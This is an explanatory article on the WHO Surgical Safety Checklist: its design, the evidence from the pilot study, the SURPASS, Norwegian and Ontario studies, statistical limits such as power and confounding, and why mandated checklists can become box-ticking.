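# Why mandated safety checklists turn into box-ticking, and which checks keep working

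## What a safety checklist is and what the surgical one asks of a team

A safety checklist is a short list of steps that trained people already know how to carry out but may forget, skip or assume a colleague has done. Airline crews used such lists for decades before surgeons did, and ship crews and nuclear plant operators use them too. The best-known example in medicine is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It has 19 items on a single page, and a surgical team goes through them aloud at three points in an operation.

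*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced the checklist in a pilot study. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that most operating rooms in the world now have to use the checklist, but that some later studies did not find the same benefit. To explain that difference, we first need to know what people in the operating room are supposed to do.

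### Two ways of using a list

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for the US space agency NASA, described two ways that airlines use checklists. With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the new state ("flaps—15", for the wing panels that add lift at low speed) before the first pilot reads the next item. With challenge-response, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads each item from the card, both check the relevant lever or dial, and the other pilot calls out its setting. In medicine the two methods are called Read-Do and Do-Confirm, as in the study protocol *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*.

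Challenge-response gives the crew two chances to get each item right, once while setting up and once while checking. A do-list has no separate check, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence. Do-lists for large aircraft also tend to be long and slow. The weakness of challenge-response is that the pilot answering already believes the work is done. They may answer "set" only because they remember moving the lever, and the answer sounds the same as if they had just looked.

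The surgical checklist is mostly Do-Confirm. In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) tells hospitals to put one person in charge of running it, often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area and can move about the room. This coordinator asks the responsible team member each question aloud and can hold up the operation until the answer is satisfactory. WHO concedes that this power may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully. Each pause should take no more than a minute. WHO also warns that the checklist will probably be far less effective as a purely written exercise, and that the goal "is not rote recitation".

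### The three pauses

WHO places seven items before anaesthesia, seven before the first incision and five before the patient leaves the room:

| Pause | Item | Who speaks or confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | Identity, site, procedure and consent | Patient, or a guardian or relative |
| | Mark on the surgical site | Coordinator, after looking |
| | Check of anaesthesia machine and drugs | Anaesthetist |
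| | Working pulse oximeter (a monitor of blood oxygen) on the patient | Coordinator |
| | Known allergy | Anaesthetist |
| | Difficult airway, or risk of inhaling stomach contents | Anaesthetist |
| | Risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood | Anaesthetist, after asking the surgeon if unsure |
| Before incision | Introductions by name and role | Everyone in the room |
| | Patient's name, procedure and place of incision | Surgeon, anaesthetist and circulating nurse, each in turn |
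| | Antibiotic within the last 60 minutes | Whoever gives it, usually the anaesthetist |
| | Critical steps, length of operation, expected blood loss | Surgeon |
| | Concerns specific to this patient | Anaesthetist |
| | Sterility, equipment and other concerns | Scrub nurse or technologist |
| | Essential scans on display | Surgeon and coordinator |
| Before leaving the room | Name of the procedure performed | Nurse, with the surgeon and team |
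| | Counts of instruments, sponges and needles | Nurse |
| | Labels on specimens | Nurse, reading them aloud |
| | Equipment problems | Nurse |
| | Key concerns for recovery | Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse |

The first pause, the sign-in, requires at least the anaesthetist and a nurse. WHO prefers that the surgeon also attend but does not require it. Several of the questions call for further steps if the answer reveals a risk. If the patient has a difficult airway (the anaesthetist may struggle to keep the patient breathing once unconscious), anaesthesia should begin only when the anaesthetist confirms that the right equipment and a capable assistant are at the bedside. If heavy bleeding is likely, WHO strongly recommends placing at least two wide intravenous lines, or one central line, before the incision. A coordinator who knows of an allergy that the anaesthetist has missed should say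 so.

At the second pause, the time-out, the whole team stops. The nurse might ask whether everyone agrees that this is patient X, here for a hernia repair on the right side. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse must each confirm this individually, so a general murmur or silence is not enough. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nursing staff then say what they expect and what worries them. The manual allows short forms for routine operations. The surgeon can call it a routine case and give its length, and the anaesthetist can say, "I have no special concern regarding this case." These short forms save time, but someone who had given the case no thought would say the same thing.

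The sign-out often happens while the team closes the wound, and it should be finished before the surgeon leaves. The nurse confirms which procedure the team performed, since the plan may have changed during the operation. The nurse also reads the patient's name from each specimen label, because laboratories often trace errors to wrong labels.

WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the checklist. It suggests five to nine items per pause and strongly discourages removing a step just because a hospital cannot yet manage it. Checklists can grow when hospitals adapt them. The version in the Copenhagen gynaecology department that Møller and colleagues studied has 28 items, 15 of them in the sign-in.

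### Items that confirm a fact and items that make people talk

The patient's identity, the mark on the skin and the timing of the antibiotic are facts that someone can check by looking. Introductions and the review of critical events work differently. The surgeon's account of the difficult steps can't be compared with a correct answer, and its value depends on whether it tells a colleague something new, such as the need for an implant that nobody has fetched.

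WHO justifies the conversational items by pointing to gaps like these. Team members change often, and in a crisis each needs to know who the others are and what they can do. Surgeons do not consistently tell anaesthetists and nurses how much bleeding to expect. In its manual, WHO describes team communication, briefings and debriefings as the major additions to existing hospital practice and says nobody should remove them.

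The introductions and briefings are also the hardest items to measure. In the pilot study, Haynes and colleagues could count how often patients received antibiotics on time, but they could not measure how reliably teams held these conversations.

The line between the two kinds is not always clear. In a single item, the nurse reports the result of a sterility test and then raises any other concerns. Møller and colleagues use an earlier division into "procedural checks" and "communication prompts". They class the anaesthesia machine and pulse oximeter items as prompts, although both concern the state of a device.

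### From an error to a patient who comes to no harm

A check does nothing for a patient unless five things happen in order:

1. An error exists.
2. The team performs the item.
3. The performance reveals the error.
4. Someone acts on it.
5. The action prevents harm.

The antibiotic item illustrates the whole chain. Antibiotics protect best against wound infection when enough of the drug is in the blood or tissue at the time of the incision, but surgical teams are inconsistent about giving them in the hour before. If the anaesthetist has forgotten the dose, the coordinator's spoken question prompts the anaesthetist to give it before the surgeon cuts, and the patient avoids an infection. The sponge count works the same way. If a sponge is still inside the patient, the nurse's count is one short, and the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, with an X-ray if necessary.

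An invented example shows how few infections a check might prevent. In 1,000 operations, the antibiotic is late or missing in 50. The team performs the check in 40 of those, asking the question reveals the lapse in 30, and the anaesthetist gives the dose in 27. Most of these patients would have escaped infection anyway, so the 27 doses prevent perhaps two infections. If the team performed the check in only 20 of the 50 cases and the later proportions stayed the same, it would prevent about one. If the nurse ticks the box every time, the record shows 1,000 completed checks in both scenarios. In the 950 operations where the anaesthetist gave the drug on time, the tick is accurate whether or not anyone asked.

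Box-ticking breaks this chain but leaves the record intact. Someone records a check without doing it, or does it in a way that could not find an error. A nurse who marks the antibiotic item without asking is box-ticking. So is a team that mumbles agreement to a patient's name while nobody looks up, even though an auditor would hear the words on a recording. Other failures happen later in the chain and need a different remedy. For example, if a surgeon hears that the count is one sponge short and closes the wound anyway, the check worked but the surgeon ignored it.

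In WHO's design, a hospital can put the completed page in the patient's file "if desired". In the Copenhagen department, by contrast, the list appears only on the computer screen, inside the electronic medical record, and the circulating nurse is responsible for ticking every item.

### Three measures of whether a team uses the list

Reported compliance is the share of cases or items that someone, usually a member of the team being measured, has recorded as done. Observed completion is the share of items that the team carries out, as seen by an observer or on a recording. Engagement is the share of people present who stop other work and focus on the checklist while the team runs it.

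Official statistics tend to use the first of these, because it costs the least. NICE, which sets standards for health care in England, suggests in *Quality statement 6* dividing the number of operations with a completed checklist by the number of all operations, using data that staff and hospitals record locally. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, point out that the person who reports compliance in such audits also belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results.

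Measuring observed completion requires an observer and a rule for what counts as complete. Møller and colleagues scored video recordings and counted an item as complete if at least one professional spoke about it at the right stage of the operation. This test is stricter than a tick, but it cannot establish that the speaker had looked at anything, so a team can score highly even if its checks would have missed an error.

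The same researchers measured engagement by counting the people in the room and then those who were paying attention. Anyone who was opening instruments, pulling on gloves, using a phone or chatting did not count as paying attention. *Appendix I. Checklist Observation Tool and FAQs*, a form from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, uses a simpler measure. After the final pause, the observer records whether every team member was paying attention and whether the team went through the items from memory.

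## What the first studies and the Norwegian trial found

Most of the early evidence for surgical checklists comes from three studies: WHO's pilot in eight hospitals, a Dutch study of a much longer set of lists, and a Norwegian trial in which surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell sharply in all three, but it is less clear how much of the fall the checklists caused.

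### The eight-hospital pilot

Between October 2007 and September 2008, Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients who had operations before their hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 who had them afterwards. The hospitals were in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The rate of death in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, which meant about 30 deaths among the later patients instead of just under 60. The share of patients with a major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Much of that drop was in infections at the site of the operation, which fell from 6.2% to 3.4%.

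This before-and-after study compared each hospital with itself a few months earlier. Every hospital used the checklist, so anything else that improved care in those months would have made the checklist look more effective. The researchers did not randomise operating rooms because staff would have carried the new habits from one room to the next. They kept the study under a year to limit the influence of slow trends.

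*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later comparison of about 20,000 patients at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight sites. Once the checklist was in use, patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. But outcomes at the hospital had been improving from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. A slow trend like this could account for part of a drop of more than a third within a year, but probably not all of it.

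The pilot hospitals also received a lot of help. At each one, a local investigator led the project with management's backing. Haynes and colleagues told each local leader where the hospital had fallen short during the baseline period. They also supplied a training video, held a teleconference with each local team and visited every site. Local teams then introduced the checklist over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals changed where patients received their antibiotics, because doses given on the ward were often late. The pilot tested the checklist together with this support, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

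To see whether care had changed, the researchers tracked six steps: an airway assessment, use of a pulse oximeter, adequate intravenous lines when the surgical team expected heavy bleeding, timely antibiotics, spoken confirmation of the patient and site, and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so even with this much help, more than four in ten did not receive every step.

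At two hospitals, complications fell even though the share of patients receiving all six steps did not change. At one, in a high-income country, staff were already completing all six for 94% of patients, and complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The unmeasured introductions and briefings may have helped, or something unrelated to the checklist may have improved. At the other, a lower-income hospital, no patient received all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. That fall is easier to explain, because timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and sponge counts from none to 92%. These gains did not show up in the combined measure because the hospital almost never did the airway assessment.

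Complications fell significantly in both income groups, from 10.3% to 7.1% at the high-income sites and from 11.7% to 6.8% at the lower-income sites. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the lower-income sites. They also fell at the high-income sites, from 0.9% to 0.6%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Another possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is watching. Data collectors observed 37.5% of the operations directly, and the surgical teams filled in the forms themselves for the rest. The results held when Haynes and colleagues allowed for the presence of an observer, so having one in the room was not the cause. But the teams presumably knew that their hospital had joined a WHO programme and that someone was counting complications, which could have made them more careful in every operation.

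### SURPASS, from admission to discharge

A Dutch team tested a more ambitious system, the Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS), because more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room. SURPASS is a series of short lists, each signed by a particular person. *SURPASS* (2010), a newsletter from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, describes the lists. The day before surgery, staff check that the instruments and implants are available. On the ward, a doctor confirms that someone has read the test results, the surgeon marks the site, and the anaesthetist and the nurse complete their own lists. The team holds a time-out in the operating room, and more lists cover the handovers to recovery, to the ward and then home. Each hospital needed six to nine months to introduce the system.

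Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes*, reports that in the six hospitals that adopted SURPASS, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Unlike the pilot, this study had a comparison group of five similar hospitals, which collected the same data over the same period without SURPASS. Their results did not change significantly, so a general improvement in Dutch surgery is an unlikely explanation, although the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The Hawthorne effect is also less of a worry, because the researchers presented the lists to staff as a way to improve care and did not mention the study.

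The benefit varied widely between hospitals, from 0.3 to 19.5 fewer complications per 100 patients. The researchers thought this was probably because some hospitals used the lists much more than others. Staff completed a median of 80% of the items. HealthWorks Collective, a health care blog, reports 7.1 complications per 100 patients when staff completed more than the median and 18.8 when they completed less. The large difference suggests that the checks work, but complications could also have led to fewer completed items, because staff have less time for lists in an emergency and a patient who dies never reaches the discharge lists.

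Later work in Norway supports the lists used outside the operating room. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, added these lists in three departments that already used the WHO checklist. The odds of a complication fell by 27%, counting all operations whether or not staff had completed the new lists. Complications rose slightly in units that did not adopt the lists. Deaths did not change.

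### The Norwegian trial

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the new practice, and the groups switch to it one after another in random order. This lets researchers compare groups that have switched with groups that have not, and so separate the effect of the new practice from a general trend.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial, run in five surgical specialties between August 2009 and June 2010. Orthopaedics, cardiothoracic surgery and neurosurgery were at a 1,100-bed teaching hospital, and general surgery and urology were at a 300-bed community hospital. After three months of ordinary care, the specialties started using a 20-item Norwegian version of the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, with standard lectures and materials.

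Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations before the switch. Afterwards, they occurred in 11.5% of operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. The fall was significant in every specialty except general surgery. The average hospital stay also fell, from 7.8 days to 7.0. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the drop in deaths came from the community hospital, where the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, compared with a fall from 1.4% to 1.3% at the teaching hospital.

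### Operations in which staff skipped the checklist

In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) criticised the trial for excluding operations in which staff had not followed the checklist. The criticism is serious because teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when a patient is in immediate danger, and leaving out those patients would make the results look better than they were.

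After the switch, staff recorded using the whole checklist in 2,263 of 3,083 operations, part of it in 613 and none of it in 207. The 11.5% complication rate covers only those 2,263 operations. Haugen and colleagues also report a rate of 12.4% for all 3,083. Including every operation shrinks the reduction from 8.4 percentage points to 7.5, so the exclusions explain little of the result. The two rates also imply that complications occurred in about 15% of the 820 operations without full use, which is higher than 11.5%, as the critics would expect, but still well below the 19.9% before the checklist.

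Part of the criticism is still valid. The 7.5-point reduction is an unadjusted difference between two percentages. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for age, illness, type of surgery and the passage of time, they included only the operations in which staff used the full checklist.

### Five departments and a changing mix of patients

The adjustment matters because the patients changed during the trial. Orthopaedic operations rose from 32.7% of the total before the switch to 55.3% after it, and regional anaesthesia, which carries less risk than general anaesthesia, also became more common. By chance, orthopaedics, the largest specialty, switched first, and all three specialties at the teaching hospital switched before the two at the community hospital. But the change in patients doesn't seem to explain the result. Before adjustment, the odds of a complication were 1.91 times as high without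 the checklist as with it. After adjustment they were 1.95 times as high, and in a further test that allowed for changes within each specialty over time, 1.84 times.

The small number of departments is harder to fix. Patients in one department share surgeons, wards and habits of record-keeping, so thousands of operations in five departments provide less information than the same number spread over fifty. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how alike patients within a department were, because they expected this to make little difference in a stepped-wedge trial. With only five departments, the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

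Blinding was only partial. The researchers who handled the data did not know which patients belonged to which period, and nobody told the ward staff about the study. The surgical teams knew whether they were using a checklist, but not which outcomes the researchers were measuring. Surgeons or ward doctors recorded complications when patients left hospital, and the researchers compared these entries with the medical records. This comparison would catch a false entry but could easily miss a complication that nobody had written down.

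The nurses who took part in the checklist also recorded whether the team had used it. "Full use" in this trial is therefore based on the nurses' own reports rather than on observation, and teams may have only ticked the boxes in some of the 2,263 operations.

### What changed in the care of patients

Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues returned to the three specialties at the teaching hospital to find out how the checklist might have worked (*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, 2019). The share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warm-air blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. The Norwegian checklist includes items on keeping patients warm because cold patients bleed more and get more infections. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Marking of the surgical site also became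 more common, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the different mix of operations.

These improvements are too small to explain the fall in infections. Haugen and colleagues estimated that antibiotics before the incision cut the odds of infection by 46% and warm-air blankets by 76%. If both estimates are right, a rough calculation suggests the extra antibiotics and blankets would have lowered the infection rate from 7.4% to about 6.5%. The rate actually fell to 3.6%, so most of the fall must have had another cause. That could be better teamwork, other checklist items that nobody measured, or something unrelated to the checklist.

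The operations in which staff used no part of the checklist offer a clue. Haugen and colleagues report these separately:

| | Before the checklist (1,398 operations) | After, no part used (256) | After, all three parts used (1,743) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics before incision | 54.5% | 46.1% | 68.5% |
| Warm-air blankets | 35.3% | 22.7% | 46.8% |
| Surgical infection | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Respiratory complication | 8.3% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
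| Cardiac complication | 8.0% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

After the switch, infections were almost as rare when staff did not use the checklist as when they did, even though patients treated without it were less likely than patients before the switch to get timely antibiotics or warm-air blankets. Only ten of the 256 operations without the checklist led to an infection, so the low rate may be luck, or infections may have been falling in these departments for other reasons. Respiratory complications fell only when staff used the checklist, which fits better with the checklist having an effect. But in the analysis that compared all operations after the switch with those before it, and adjusted for patients, time and care, the effect on infections remained while the effect on respiratory complications was no longer clear.

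According to the 2019 paper, members of the research team stood in the operating rooms to observe and give advice, met the surgical teams two weeks and two months after the start, and put up posters outside the rooms showing how often staff used the checklist. Like the pilot, the trial tested a checklist together with a great deal of attention. The Hawthorne effect is a stronger objection to the trial because none of this attention came before the switch, whereas the pilot had data collectors at work in both periods.

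### The systematic reviews

A Connecticut study in the review by de Jager and colleagues suggests how much the attention might matter. Complications occurred in 23.6% of past operations, in 15.9% after staff had attended three team training sessions, and in 8.2% when trained teams also used a checklist. Half of the improvement appeared with training alone, although the 8.2% figure is based on only 73 operations.

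The results of the 25 studies were mixed. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. Only four studies had a comparison group over the same period. De Jager and colleagues also doubted some of the largest improvements. If about half of surgical complications are preventable, a checklist that caught every preventable error could cut complications by only about half, yet some studies reported falls of 60% or more.

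The review includes one trial that randomised individual patients, 700 of them at a hospital in India. The death rate was 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it, but the overall complication rate did not differ significantly. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group, and they may have carried habits from one group to the other.

The effect also looked weaker in rich countries. Complications fell significantly in 5 of 14 studies there, compared with 5 of 6 in developing countries. Deaths fell significantly in none of the 13 studies in rich countries and in 3 of the 4 in developing countries. Hospitals in developing countries may have more preventable harm to begin with, and those in rich countries may already have been making many of the checks. De Jager and colleagues call such explanations largely speculative.

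The count of zero is less reliable than it looks. It includes a Dutch study of 25,513 patients in which deaths fell significantly once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The review also places the pilot's first site, where deaths fell from 1.0% to zero, in Jordan, but Haynes and colleagues state that this site was in a high-income country. Most studies were too small to detect a realistic change. If a checklist cut deaths from 5 to 4 per 1,000 patients, researchers would need about 70,000 patients before its introduction and 70,000 after to have a good chance of detecting the fall. Ontario's study of 215,741 operations was large enough to detect a change of roughly that size and found no significant fall.

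More recent reviews are more favourable, partly because of how they count results. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but those 12 include Ontario, where the difference was small and non-significant. Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) pooled 11 studies covering 453,292 patients in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*. The odds of death were 25% lower with a checklist, and the odds of a complication were 27% lower. However, results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so these averages may be a poor guide to what any one hospital can expect.

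One of the 11 was their own International Surgical Outcomes Study (ISOS), which followed 44,814 patients having planned surgery at 497 hospitals in 27 countries in 2014. About 90% of them had an operation with a checklist. After adjustment for age, illness and type of surgery, these patients' odds of dying in hospital were about half those of the other patients, but their odds of a complication were the same, which is odd for a tool meant to prevent complications. One possible reason is that hospitals that use checklists are better at saving patients after a complication. Abbott and colleagues caution that the lower death rate could simply reflect better overall care at hospitals where checklists are routine.

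## What happened when checklists were rolled out to whole health systems

In the early studies, researchers introduced the checklist at a few hospitals and stayed to help. Governments then asked every hospital to use it, often with far less support. Ontario, England and Scotland made it compulsory, while hospitals in South Carolina could choose whether to take part. Deaths after surgery fell steeply in Scotland. They also fell in the South Carolina hospitals that finished the programme, but barely changed in Ontario. England's main evaluation began after the mandate, so it had no earlier results for comparison.

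### Ontario

In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario, with more than 13 million people, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals reported the percentage of operations in which a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, judged that the team had completed the checklist. The health ministry did not require formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways. Reported compliance across the province was 92% between April and June 2010 and at least 98% after that.

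Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked all 133 of the province's surgical hospitals when they had started using the checklist. They were able to analyse 101 hospitals, which had adopted it between June 2008 and September 2010. For each one they compared two three-month windows, one ending three months before adoption and the other starting three months after it. If a hospital began on 1 July, as Global News explained, the windows ran from January to March and from October to December. The first windows contained 109,341 operations and the second 106,370. These are the results after adjustment for age, illness, type of surgery and other differences between patients:

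| Outcome | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | No |
| Any complication | 3.86% | 3.82% | No |
| Emergency department visit | 10.44% | 10.55% | No |
| Readmission | 3.11% | 3.14% | No |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% | Yes |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | 0.03% | 0.07% | Yes |

The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.80 to 1.03. For complications, the ratio was 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03). Blood clots more than doubled, but a checklist seems unlikely to have caused them. Hospitals may have started looking for clots more often or recording them differently.

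No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. This is weak evidence either way, because a typical hospital performed about 650 operations in each window and would expect only four or five deaths.

O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, found much the same in children. The ministry had required hospitals to use the checklist since September 2009. The researchers compared the 12 months up to the end of that month with the 12 months from October 2010, after public reporting began. In 28,772 operations at 116 hospitals, the share of children with a complication went from 4.08% to 4.12%. Some hospitals had adopted the checklist before it was required, which would weaken the comparison slightly. Only one child died across both periods, so the study can't show whether checklists affect deaths among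 children.

### What "no significant effect" rules out

A result like Ontario's could mean that the checklist did nothing, or that its effect was too small for the study to detect. A short calculation shows how small. Each window had about 108,000 operations, and about 0.68% of patients died on average. The standard error of the difference between two such death rates, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

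√(2 × 0.0068 × 0.9932 ÷ 108,000) ≈ 0.00035, or 0.035 percentage points.

Researchers conventionally want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is roughly 0.1 percentage points. The Ontario study could therefore reliably detect a fall from 0.71% to about 0.61%, a relative reduction of 14%. This calculation treats every operation as independent, but patients at the same hospital share staff and routines, so the real threshold is probably somewhat higher.

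The Ontario study would almost certainly have detected a drop in deaths as large as the one in the WHO pilot, where deaths nearly halved. The largest reduction within its 95% interval is about 20%. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three earlier before-and-after studies, in which the risk of death with a checklist was 0.57 times the risk without one (interval 0.42 to 0.76). Even the smallest reduction in that interval, 24%, is larger than any in the Ontario interval.

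The study was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. If the true effect was the relative fall of about 8.5% that the researchers observed, a study of this size would have only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A fall of that size would mean six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, or around 260 a year at Ontario's volume of surgery. The data are consistent with both that benefit and no effect. Surgical death rates tend to fall over time anyway, so even a real decline may not have come from the checklist.

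The limit on complications is tighter, since the interval allows a reduction of about 10% at most, compared with more than a third in the pilot. But Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative records, which are less accurate than a review of patients' charts. Complications are much easier to miscount than deaths, and if hospitals miss or miscode many of them, a real improvement will look smaller than it was.

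### Objections to the Ontario study

Two prominent supporters of the checklist disputed what the study showed. Gawande, a surgeon who had led WHO's work on the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that it was very hard to conclude anything from the study. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. He was open about favouring checklists, and in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) he recalled first thinking that something must be wrong with the study.

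Leape and Gawande both thought the Ontario researchers had looked too soon. Leape wrote that even full use of the checklist was unlikely to have an effect within three months, according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Gawande pointed to a training programme in 74 US veterans' hospitals, where deaths took three months to start falling and then fell in every quarter for a year. But the second period studied in Ontario ran from three to six months after adoption, so a similar decline should have begun to appear. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer and shorter periods. The study of children covered a full year of operations.

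The pilot had found large benefits within a year, at hospitals that took no more than a month to introduce the checklist. Gawande answers that a few hospitals with eager leaders can change in weeks but a whole health system can't. He may be right, but then the problem is how Ontario introduced the checklist, and a longer window would help only if teams went on to use it properly.

Alex Haynes, who led the pilot study, and Gawande raised another objection in a 2019 *BMJ* debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues). They argued that most of Ontario's operations were minor, such as eye surgery and keyhole surgery on joints. Day surgery did make up 61% of the total, and eye operations about 20%, and few of these patients die, with or without a checklist.

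Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, and among emergency patients from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither change was statistically significant. Including day surgery barely reduced the study's power, because inpatients accounted for roughly 95% of the deaths. If we repeat the power calculation for inpatients alone, the smallest fall in deaths the study could reliably detect is still about 14%. Complications among inpatients did not fall significantly either, and the confidence interval allows for a reduction of about 8% at most.

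The hardest objection to answer is that many teams may not have used the checklist. Leape suspected that true compliance was far below the reported 98%, because whoever has to fill in the form will make sure every box is ticked. Leape also noticed that 90% of the hospitals that sent in their checklist had used an unmodified standard version. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Leape's view that this was a sign staff had not worked together to adapt the list to their hospital.

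Urbach and colleagues did not observe teams at work, so they could not rule out poor adherence, which their paper mentions as a possible explanation for the results. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals in the study, 97 said they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. The researchers' question was broad enough to cover anything from a single lecture to months of coaching, so the answers don't show that the support was good. Still, it would be misleading to describe Ontario's rollout as unsupported.

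In a later reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) wrote that few people had considered the simpler explanation that the early studies had exaggerated the benefit. Hospitals in North America had monitored patients' blood oxygen during surgery for decades, and accreditation bodies had long required staff to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity. A checklist can't add much when staff already do the checks on it. The researchers also pointed out that they had used the same method as the before-and-after studies their critics accepted. If supporters blame every disappointing result on poor use, no result can count against the checklist. Testing Leape's explanation would require measuring use separately from results.

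### Why completed checklists look so effective

Comparing operations in which the team completed the checklist with operations in which it did not can mislead, as a study at a university hospital in Utrecht shows. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues followed 25,513 adults before and after the hospital made the checklist mandatory. The death rate fell from 3.1% to 2.8%, according to Fox News' *Study surgery checklist works but benefits vary*, and the fall was statistically significant only after adjustment.

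Teams completed the whole checklist in just 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report the odds of death in each group, compared with patients who had surgery before the checklist:

| Use of the checklist | Odds of death compared with before | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Partial | 1.16 | 0.95 to 1.41 |
| None | 1.57 | 1.31 to 1.89 |

The 77% lower odds of death among patients whose teams completed the checklist probably overstate its effect, because those patients were likely healthier to begin with. In the last row, patients whose teams skipped the checklist had 57% higher odds of death than patients before its introduction, even though both groups received much the same care. That increase can't be an effect of the checklist. The likely explanation is that teams skip it most often when a patient is in danger, as critics of the Norwegian trial argued.

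An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a hospital performs 900 planned operations, in which 1% of patients die, and 100 emergency operations, in which 20% die. The checklist has no effect on anyone. Staff complete it in 600 of the planned operations but in only 10 of the emergencies.

- With a completed checklist, 8 of 610 patients die, or 1.3%.
- Without one, 21 of 390 patients die, or 5.4%.

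The checklist appears to cut deaths by three quarters, although the hospital would have had the same 29 deaths without it. Adjusting for the type of operation would correct this error here, because the example has only two types. In a real hospital, the database may not record some of the reasons teams skip a checklist, such as sudden bleeding or an alarming change in the patient's condition.

Comparing all patients before the checklist with all patients after it avoids this problem, because it includes patients whether or not their form was completed. In Utrecht, the raw death rate fell by about a tenth between the two periods, close to the fall in Ontario.

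### England

In January 2009, the month the pilot study appeared, the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England and Wales to adopt the checklist within 12 months. Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues explain in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* that this ruled out both a randomised trial and a before-and-after study of the mandate. They could only compare operations in which teams used the checklist to different degrees, and the same type of comparison was misleading in Utrecht.

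Researchers followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals between March 2010 and June 2011. Teams completed at least one of the checklist's three parts in 96.7% of operations and all three in 62.1%. Complications occurred in 9.7% of patients when the team completed everything and in 16.9% when it completed nothing. After adjustment, full completion was associated with 43% lower odds of a complication. The researchers found no link between completion and deaths, but only 0.9% of patients died, so they had little chance of detecting one.

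Mayer and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients more carefully than most researchers had. They used a score that combines a patient's physical condition with the severity of the operation, and allowed for differences between surgeons and hospitals. The adjustment hardly changed the association, so the measured differences between patients do not explain it. But the group with no checklist contained only about 220 patients, and the researchers acknowledge that completing a checklist may simply be a sign that a team already cared about safety.

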